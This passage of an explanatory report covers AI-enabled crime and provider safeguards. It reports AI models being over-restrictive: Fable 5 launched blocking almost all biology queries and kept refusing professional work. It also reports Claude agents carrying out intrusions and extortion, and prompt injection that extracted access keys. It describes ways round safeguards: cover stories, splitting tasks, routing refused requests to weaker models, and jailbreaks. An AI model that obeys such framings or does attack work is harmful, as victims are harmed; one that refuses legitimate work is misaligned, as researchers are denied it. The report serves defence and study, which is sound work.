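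Another worry is that AI systems could run swarms of fake accounts that coordinate, adapt to responses and make a fringe opinion look popular. Because such a swarm would mislead people about what others think, the strength of its arguments would matter less. Some organisations are apparently building parts of this. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked internal documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy is using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents are evidence of intent and technical work, but not of any effect on voters. The large Chinese police operation that OpenAI described still relied on hundreds of people, and most of its posts got no response from real users. Swarms may become more effective as agents improve, but for now the concern is mainly theoretical.

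Text planted for chatbots to repeat would avoid the problem of demand, because the user asks the question and already trusts the source of the answer. According to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), language models occasionally give answers that link directly to websites and social media content from foreign information operations. This shows that the material reaches users, but not that it changes their opinions. Velez and colleagues did not test this route, though they think biased sources could have larger effects than their covert instructions did. The audience for any one political claim may still be small. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

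## Computer intrusion and extortion with AI agents

Fraudsters and propagandists use language models mostly to produce text. Hackers at first did the same, asking for explanations, phishing emails and corrections to their code. In 2025, some hackers gave models direct access to computers, and the models carried out parts of the attacks.

### From advice to action

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next command. Programmers use agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and test software. Breaking into a network is similar work, because an intruder also has to explore an unfamiliar system, try a command, read the error message and try again.

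A hacker who uses a chatbot has to copy each suggestion into another program, interpret the result and ask a new question. An agent does most of this by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the change to models that had become better at coding and following complex instructions, could work in long loops, and could use other software, including security programs.

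### A criminal who extorted 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal get into networks and copied data. The criminal threatened to publish the data, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

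Claude also helped with the extortion. It read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note with figures from those records and threats tailored to the regulations in the victim's industry. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

The criminal gave Claude the goal, a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic's accounts differ on how much else the criminal decided. In August the company wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November it compared the case with a more automated one and wrote that people had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal watched the work and often redirected it.

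The stolen data included social security numbers, patients' records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid.

### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked like routine technical work, and the operators claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

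According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They chose the targets, and they approved the move from exploring a system to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

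The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, based on the pace and number of requests. It is a weaker measure of how much the outcome depended on people, who had also built the software that ran the campaign.

The group got into only a handful of its targets. Anthropic said that they included major technology companies and government agencies, but did not name them. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic initially said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

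The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source programs for security testing. It added software to coordinate them, which other groups could also build.

### The 2026 cases

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated now worked this way. Publicly available software reproduced much of what the espionage group had built for itself. The table shows four of the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

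| Who acted | What Claude did | What people decided | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Each target, and changes to the automated system | More than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency, and mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts |
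| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data extortion group | Explored networks, wrote and ran programs, and extracted data | General goals, and how to profit from the data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, and surveyed foreign governments' networks | How to develop the system and use its findings | Students' data from an education company, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
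| A lone French-speaking activist | Developed attack software and managed other agents | Which political organisations to attack, and what to publish | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and a site for looking up people linked to a political movement |

Some of these attacks were very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The same affiliate had also broken into a software provider and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers compromised three servers within 13 minutes.

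More automation did not always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. People also generally decided whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

Anthropic argues that automation makes attacks cheaper without much changing the possible gain, so targets that were once not worth the trouble become attractive. This applies Herley's argument about Nigerian scam emails to hacking, and it means that small organisations can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack.

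Anthropic also concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases support this less well than they support the point about labour. Anthropic linked the Russian operation to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. One of the Chinese operators had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist's campaign shows how much one person can do with agents, but Anthropic did not establish how skilled that person was without them. A better example of AI replacing skill is the August 2025 report's account of North Korean operatives who held remote jobs at technology companies and apparently could not do basic technical tasks without Claude.

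### Reports from governments and other companies

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most hackers do. Governments and other companies have since reported similar attacks, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency warned the same month of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments.

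Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that their system succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces. Anthropic had announced a similar first a year earlier, but people still approved the main steps of that campaign.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which hackers used or probably used AI, gives a rough idea of the trend. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 incidents from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. In the others, it only assisted a person.

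The list counts published reports, so the rise from 0% to 45% may partly reflect what people choose to publish. A security company is more likely to write about an agent that broke into a network than about a hacker who had a chatbot correct some code. Only 57 of the list's 289 incidents since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify the users' activities under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

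Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between systems inside a network they had broken into. Most of these users therefore wanted help preparing an attack, and few resembled the groups in Anthropic's best-known cases.

The 67.3% does not show how common malware development is among people who misuse Claude. Suppose 1,000 users ask for malware and another 1,000 only want phishing emails translated. If Anthropic catches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it bans 600 malware developers and 100 translators. Malware developers then make up 86% of the banned accounts but only half of the people misusing the model. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably distorts the sample further, because someone who asks only two questions gives investigators little to classify. The typical account in the sample had used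 16 techniques.

The sample is also weak evidence of a trend. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share of accounts scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They said better detection may explain part of the increase. The score combines the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage, so a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded.

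The users' behaviour changed much less than their scores. The most common techniques and the typical number used per account stayed roughly the same. Use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Hackers may have moved toward more dangerous work, but a small shift in behaviour could also have moved many accounts from low to medium risk.

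The number of techniques users employed was a poor indicator of their skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The Chinese espionage group used 30, no more than many medium-risk accounts, but received the highest possible risk score because its software linked the steps of an attack together.

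### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

OpenAI's findings from 2025 seem much less alarming. In October, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described three groups of banned accounts, whose users wrote in Russian, Korean and Chinese and wanted help with malware or phishing. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used new tactics or gained new offensive abilities from its models. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, said attackers were mostly improving their existing tactics, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

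The products explain more of the difference than the date of the report does. A provider can see far more of an attack when its own agent carries it out. In Anthropic's main cases, Claude ran commands on the victims' systems, and 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code. The users in OpenAI's cases took text and code away from ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify what they did with it. The date explains little because Anthropic had published the extortion case two months before the report and had already detected the espionage campaign.

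OpenAI considered whether attackers could do something they could not have learned from public sources, while Anthropic considered how much faster, wider and deeper their attacks became. The two companies mostly agree on OpenAI's question, since Anthropic wrote that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique. The Chinese group came closest to a new ability when one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, but skilled people found such flaws long before AI. Familiar methods can still do more harm when one person can use them against 42 organisations.

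OpenAI's finding is also now out of date. Its models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". The paper is a plan for promoting AI-powered defence, so it is better evidence of the company's changed view than of the attacks.

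By August, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's 2026 intrusion cases provide little evidence of what criminals could do with such a model, because none involved Anthropic's strongest models, and the company restricts the use of those models for hacking.

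### Stolen keys and connected systems

Businesses that adopt language models also give intruders new things to steal, such as API keys. An API key is a secret string of characters that a company's software sends with each request so that the model's provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model in the company's name. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code, websites or apps by mistake. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets.

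A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. The requests appear to come from the owner, which makes the attacker harder to identify. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Stolen keys also make bans less effective, because blocking a key cuts off a legitimate customer while the attacker switches to another stolen key.

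The other new risk comes from connecting models to company systems such as email, databases and payment software. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model may follow them. The damage depends on what the model can access. An attacker gains little if the model can only draft replies, but may get customers' data if it can also open the customer database.

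A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms used prompt injection against an AI vendor. The hidden instructions made the vendor's automated testing system reveal its access keys for several providers' models. The criminal used these keys to continue attacking the vendor and others, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

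In all the cases Anthropic described, the thieves took keys from customers and did not get into Anthropic's own systems. Attackers can therefore use a provider's models through customers' accounts even when the provider protects its own network well.

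## How providers detect and block misuse

Providers found most of the misuse described so far on their own systems, sometimes only after weeks of activity. They try to stop it at several points, so that a criminal has to get past every safeguard, none of which is reliable alone. Anthropic calls this approach "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A hypothetical request shows how the layers work together. A scammer posing as a lawyer asks a chatbot to translate the sentence "We have recovered your money, and our 15% service fee is due before we can release it." According to OpenAI, the fake law firms described earlier made similar requests, mostly asking ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets and sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer.

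### What the model refuses

Refusal training is the first obstacle to misuse. The model answers or declines based on the request, the rest of the conversation and any standing instructions from the app's developer. It will almost certainly translate the sentence about the fee, because nothing in that sentence shows that the recovered money doesn't exist. A genuine firm might send the same words, and a worried victim might paste them in to ask whether they are a scam.

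Refusal training works better on openly harmful requests, and Anthropic's 2026 cases show that it weakens quickly as requests become less explicit. Claude refused nine out of ten of the direct, plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards were less consistent on the rest of the developer's work, which looked like ordinary web development. Claude also refused to profile people or write propaganda for two units linked to Iran's security agencies, but it often agreed to write code for their surveillance software.

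Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese security services. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for them but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under control. In another case, Claude helped them over many sessions, and no safeguard intervened.

Some refusals limited what an operation could do. A Russian operator who ran propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

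Skilled testers can defeat refusal training much more often than these cases suggest. In 2025, Anthropic tested a model against a set of advanced jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On its own, the model blocked only 14% of them. This figure is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary harmful requests, because the test used only jailbreaks.

### Classifiers that read requests and replies

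Many providers add classifiers, which run alongside the model and can stop a reply that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic builds its "constitutional classifiers" from a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model then writes many example conversations that follow or break the rules, and the classifier learns to tell them apart.

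Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers system judged requests and replies separately, although a reply that looks harmless alone may be plainly harmful when read with its request. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version used a new classifier that read both together, which cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

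To use less computing power, the researchers screen exchanges with a linear probe before running the larger classifier. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange seems. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing power. According to UNU, the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The larger classifier checks only those, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

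| | First version, 2025 | Second version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.4% of jailbreaks in an automated test, against 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two versions were tested against attacks in different ways, so the results don't show how much safer the second version is. The other two rows are easier to compare and matter a great deal in practice. Cunningham and colleagues note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version, that the earlier system's cost and refusals had limited its use. They measured the 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic. At that rate, a provider that handles a billion harmless requests still refuses 500,000 of them.

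The testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the second version. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got the model to answer all eight dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. On a set of very difficult science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74% to as little as 32%. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

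A classifier can also limit harm without ending misuse, by pushing people toward weaker models. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting highly dangerous bird flu viruses to mammals. Classifiers on its stronger models blocked this subject, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

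These classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules. The measurements above concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has separate classifiers for hacking, but these are not meant to catch fraud that involves no malware. The company says that other classifiers cover some of the remaining subjects, but the sentence about the lawyer's fee would be hard for any of them to classify. Three widely used moderation tools flagged none of the romance-scam conversations described earlier.

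### Why intent shows only across many sessions

OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives an example that no classifier could sensibly block: members of a covert influence operation had ChatGPT extract usernames from text, remove links and arrange data for a worksheet.

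Providers therefore also examine accounts over time. An automated system can compare a user's requests across sessions and check sign-up details, payment methods and connections to other accounts. Suppose the fake lawyer's account has translated the same fee demand for 40 different people. It has also produced bar association membership cards, as the real network did, and the supposed lawyers work for six firms. Any one of these requests could be innocent, but together they are very unlikely to be.

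Anthropic encountered a similar case involving a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The manager used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. These tasks seemed mundane, but in other sessions Claude helped write briefings that openly described routing the goods through a third country to evade European trade controls.

A longer record doesn't always show what a user intends. Another researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, which is plausible, since scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. But the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed the work because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that no classifier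 can reliably determine an expert's intentions in such a field.

The researchers may not know the purpose of their own work either. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research. In its biology cases, Anthropic named no one and did not accuse the people involved of intending harm. It banned the venom researcher for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than intent to make a weapon.

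Account-level review also fails when one operation splits its work across many accounts or several providers. The network of dating apps used other companies' models to generate images and suggest replies, so no provider could see the whole fraud from its own records.

### Why a good detector accuses mostly honest people

Scammers are rare among the users of a popular chatbot, so false alarms are as much of a problem as in email filtering. Suppose a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 are scammers, and its detector catches 95% of the scammers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The detector flags 9,500 scammers and 999,990 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are scammers.

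The arithmetic is easiest to follow with odds. Before the check, there is one scammer for every 99,999 honest users. The detector is 950 times as likely to flag a scammer as an honest user (95% divided by 0.1%), so

odds after the check = odds before the check × 950

This gives about one scammer for every 105 honest people among the flagged users. If a second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds by 950 again, to about nine scammers for every honest person. About 90% of the users flagged by both checks are then scammers, but at least one check misses 975 of the 10,000 scammers.

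This result depends mostly on the two checks being independent. The table shows what happens if the second check catches the same number of scammers but repeats some of the first check's false alarms.

| Checks (invented figures) | Scammers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 9,025 | 1,000 | 90% |
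| Second check repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 9,025 | 99,999 | 8.3% |
| Second check repeats half of the false alarms | 9,025 | 499,995 | 1.8% |

In practice, different checks usually share some mistakes because they look at similar evidence. A novelist writing about a romance scammer can produce the same text as a real one, and so can a bank employee preparing a course on fraud. Any two programs that judge the text are likely to flag both the novelist and the employee. Both programs will probably also miss scammers who only ask for polite translations.

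Checks that use different evidence should overlap less in what they catch. Anthropic combined its probe with its larger classifier because it found that they caught partly different things. If the probe flags 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refuses 0.05% of harmless ones, the later stage must clear about 99 in every 100 harmless exchanges that reach it. But both stages rely on the same conversation, so a payment record or a victim's report would be more independent evidence. Even a suspicious internet address isn't entirely separate evidence, because people who hide their location for honest reasons may share addresses with criminals.

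A provider should require stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm to an honest user if the alarm were false. Wrongly refusing one reply annoys the user, while wrongly closing an account can make someone lose years of work. As an intermediate step, Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who fail to do so.

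### From a flagged account to a ban

Human investigators can examine more evidence than any automated check, but there are few investigators. If each account took ten minutes to review, the accounts flagged by the single detector in the example would take about 168,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 people. With two independent checks, one person could finish in less than a year. Providers therefore have to use automated checks to narrow down the accounts before anyone reviews them.

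Blocked requests can help investigators find wider misuse. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a user's requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so there was no immediate harm to prevent, but the work was planned for a military institute. Investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

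Other cases begin outside the company. Anthropic found the Russian operator in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT, which runs the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. INPACT also independently confirmed who was involved. Such help matters because a provider cannot track a propaganda article or a piece of software once the user copies it elsewhere. For influence operations, Anthropic's investigators use public sources to find out where the material appeared and whether anyone read it.

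When investigators are confident enough, they ban the accounts and often use what they learned to build new automated checks. A ban can't undo the help a user has already received. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic closed the account, the service was running its own copy of the platform on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

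Banned users can also return. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days, using new identities. Anthropic tries to attribute accounts to an organisation so that it can close them together, but this depends on finding the connections between them. This approach may also lead it to close accounts with little evidence against them individually. Of the nine accounts it linked to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

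When providers share intelligence, one provider's discovery can help another. Anthropic gave the details of the dating-app network to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the network used. In 2025 OpenAI used a report from Anthropic to link an influence operation on Claude to an actor OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT a year earlier. OpenAI has since noted that misuse is seldom limited to one platform, and that an operation may use different models at different stages.

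But a warning helps only if the company that receives it acts on it, and criminals can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform for life scientists sent it to a competitor's model instead. No provider can ban someone from using an open-weight model they have downloaded.

### Stronger abilities for verified users

When an attacker and a security professional could make the same request, a provider can ask for proof of who is making it. Anthropic divides computer security requests into four groups. For its model Fable 5, it blocks work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing programs that exploit a flaw, although security professionals do this every day to test their clients' defences. It allows some lower-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems, and aims to allow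 ordinary debugging and repairs. The company said it would keep blocking high-risk dual use until it had better ways to restrict access to trusted users.

Anthropic already offers such access to a small number of organisations. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists models with less restrictive safeguards.

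OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme started with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added further tiers for people willing to show that they work in cyber defence. Companies can apply for a whole team. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's rules, which forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. The company also offered $10 million in API credits to teams that do defensive work. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised model, to American and British government institutes to test its abilities and safeguards.

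Verification changes the starting odds in the base-rate example. If one in 1,000 applicants were a criminal, instead of one in 100,000 users, almost half of the people flagged by a single check as good as the one above would be criminals. The provider also knows an applicant's name and perhaps their employer, so it knows whom to hold responsible.

Providers still have to monitor verified users, because an identity check can't show what someone will do later. One criminal who broke into companies and extorted them claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims for reporting security flaws. Such a person could have presented a real professional record. Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes and the companies that test its models.

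Such programmes probably favour people at established organisations, who can document their work more easily than a student or an independent researcher. They may also exclude people because of where they live, whatever their intentions.

### False refusals

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it made the margin wider than for any earlier model.

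The blocking of legitimate questions affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts, and the number of biology-related questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. People could ask about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

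Security work had a similar problem. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The benefit may have been small, because Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. According to Anthropic, the later Fable 5.1 triggered fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the company's less capable Opus 5.

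Most users rarely encountered these filters. Early figures from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Even so, fallbacks could have occurred in almost 5% of sessions, far above the 0.05% of harmless requests that the earlier classifiers refused. The figures differ partly because a session contains many requests and some fallbacks were justified, but the wider margin and the additional subjects surely matter too. Interconnects called the biology and security filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but accepted Anthropic's reasons for them. It objected more strongly to separate restrictions on developing advanced language models, which can hinder AI researchers.

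A false alarm can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even if the user receives no answer, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to three subjects, including biology, where the company says its false alarms are least common.

### Privacy

A provider has to keep some record of sessions to find a pattern across many of them. This conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which a provider agrees not to store a business customer's requests and replies. Hospitals, banks and law firms may want this arrangement to protect their own clients, but it also protects criminals. The platform for life scientists used it to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic makes exceptions to zero data retention to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it does not store the text.

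With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic said the change did not affect consumer accounts because it already stored their conversations.

Some businesses would not accept the new rule. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system is meant to look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, without OpenAI having to retain the data. Anthropic changed its policy when it released Fable 5.1. The Stack reports that business customers can now store the records in their own cloud storage and decide how long to keep them, but Anthropic's systems must still be able to monitor the records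 for misuse.

Both approaches reduce the amount of sensitive text the provider holds. But a brief warning contains less evidence than a full conversation, so an investigator may find it harder to tell whether the customer is a criminal or a novelist.

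## Access through resellers, criminal services and downloadable models

A criminal banned by one provider can open a new account, buy access from a reseller, switch to a less strict provider, pay for a criminal chat service or download an open-weight model. A ban prevents harm only to the extent that these alternatives are slower, more expensive or less capable than the model the criminal lost.

The simplest response is to open more accounts. According to Anthropic, one operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Other operators use several providers. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50.

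### Resellers

A reseller buys or steals access to a model and sells it on. Much of the demand comes from countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, such as China, Russia and Iran. Resellers open thousands of accounts under false names, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from companies. When the provider closes some of the accounts, the resellers move their customers to others. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly shifted its requests to a second pool. Some of its accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

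Resellers also make account-level review less useful, because one account can contain many people's requests. One relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a complete grant application for research on how the group of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system. An investigator reviewing the whole account would have seen many unrelated subjects rather than one person's project.

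Customers of resellers take risks too. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Some people use a closed model without knowing it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. Anthropic can ban Moonshot's accounts, but it has little way to ban customers who have no Anthropic account of their own.

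### Dividing work among several models

Operators can keep using a strict model for the requests it accepts and send the rest elsewhere. The developer of the covert platform for life scientists built this routing into the software. An automatic test submitted requests that Claude normally refuses and failed if the software sent any of them to Claude. Claude wrote much of the software after the developer described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

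Safeguards can also drive people to another model. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's replies about hacking to train their own model. Fable's safeguards interfered, so they switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company. Anthropic reports that they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, since investigators can seldom tell why someone changed models.

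The dating network used each company's model for a different job, so if one company had banned the network, the operators would have had to replace only that model.

The surveillance platform in Mali kept running after Anthropic's ban. The consultant had used Claude to design and program it, but a local model can write a dossier on any phone number without a check for a court order. Summarising call records takes a much less capable model than building such a system does.

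### Criminal chat services in 2023

In 2023, criminals began to sell chatbots with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, advertised for writing malware and phishing emails. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers searched 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 that advertised 14 services between them. The number of such listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023. The researchers also found 198 similar projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people can publish custom chatbots.

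Most of the services were thin wrappers around mainstream models. Of the seven whose underlying model the researchers could identify, six used OpenAI's. Some of these sent jailbreaks to GPT-3.5, while others used older models that would answer almost any request. The seventh used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 without safeguards. The most expensive service cost $199 a month, about half the $399 that one seller charged for a conventional computer worm. WormGPT took in at least $28,325 in under two months.

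The services varied widely in quality, and price did not predict it. The best service produced code that compiled and escaped antivirus programs in 67% of tests, and the worst did so in 5%. When the researchers asked for attacks on two specific software flaws, only 22 of the 50 resulting programs compiled, and none of those worked. Survey participants, 83 in all, recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of older ones written by people. Some sellers defrauded their customers. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing.

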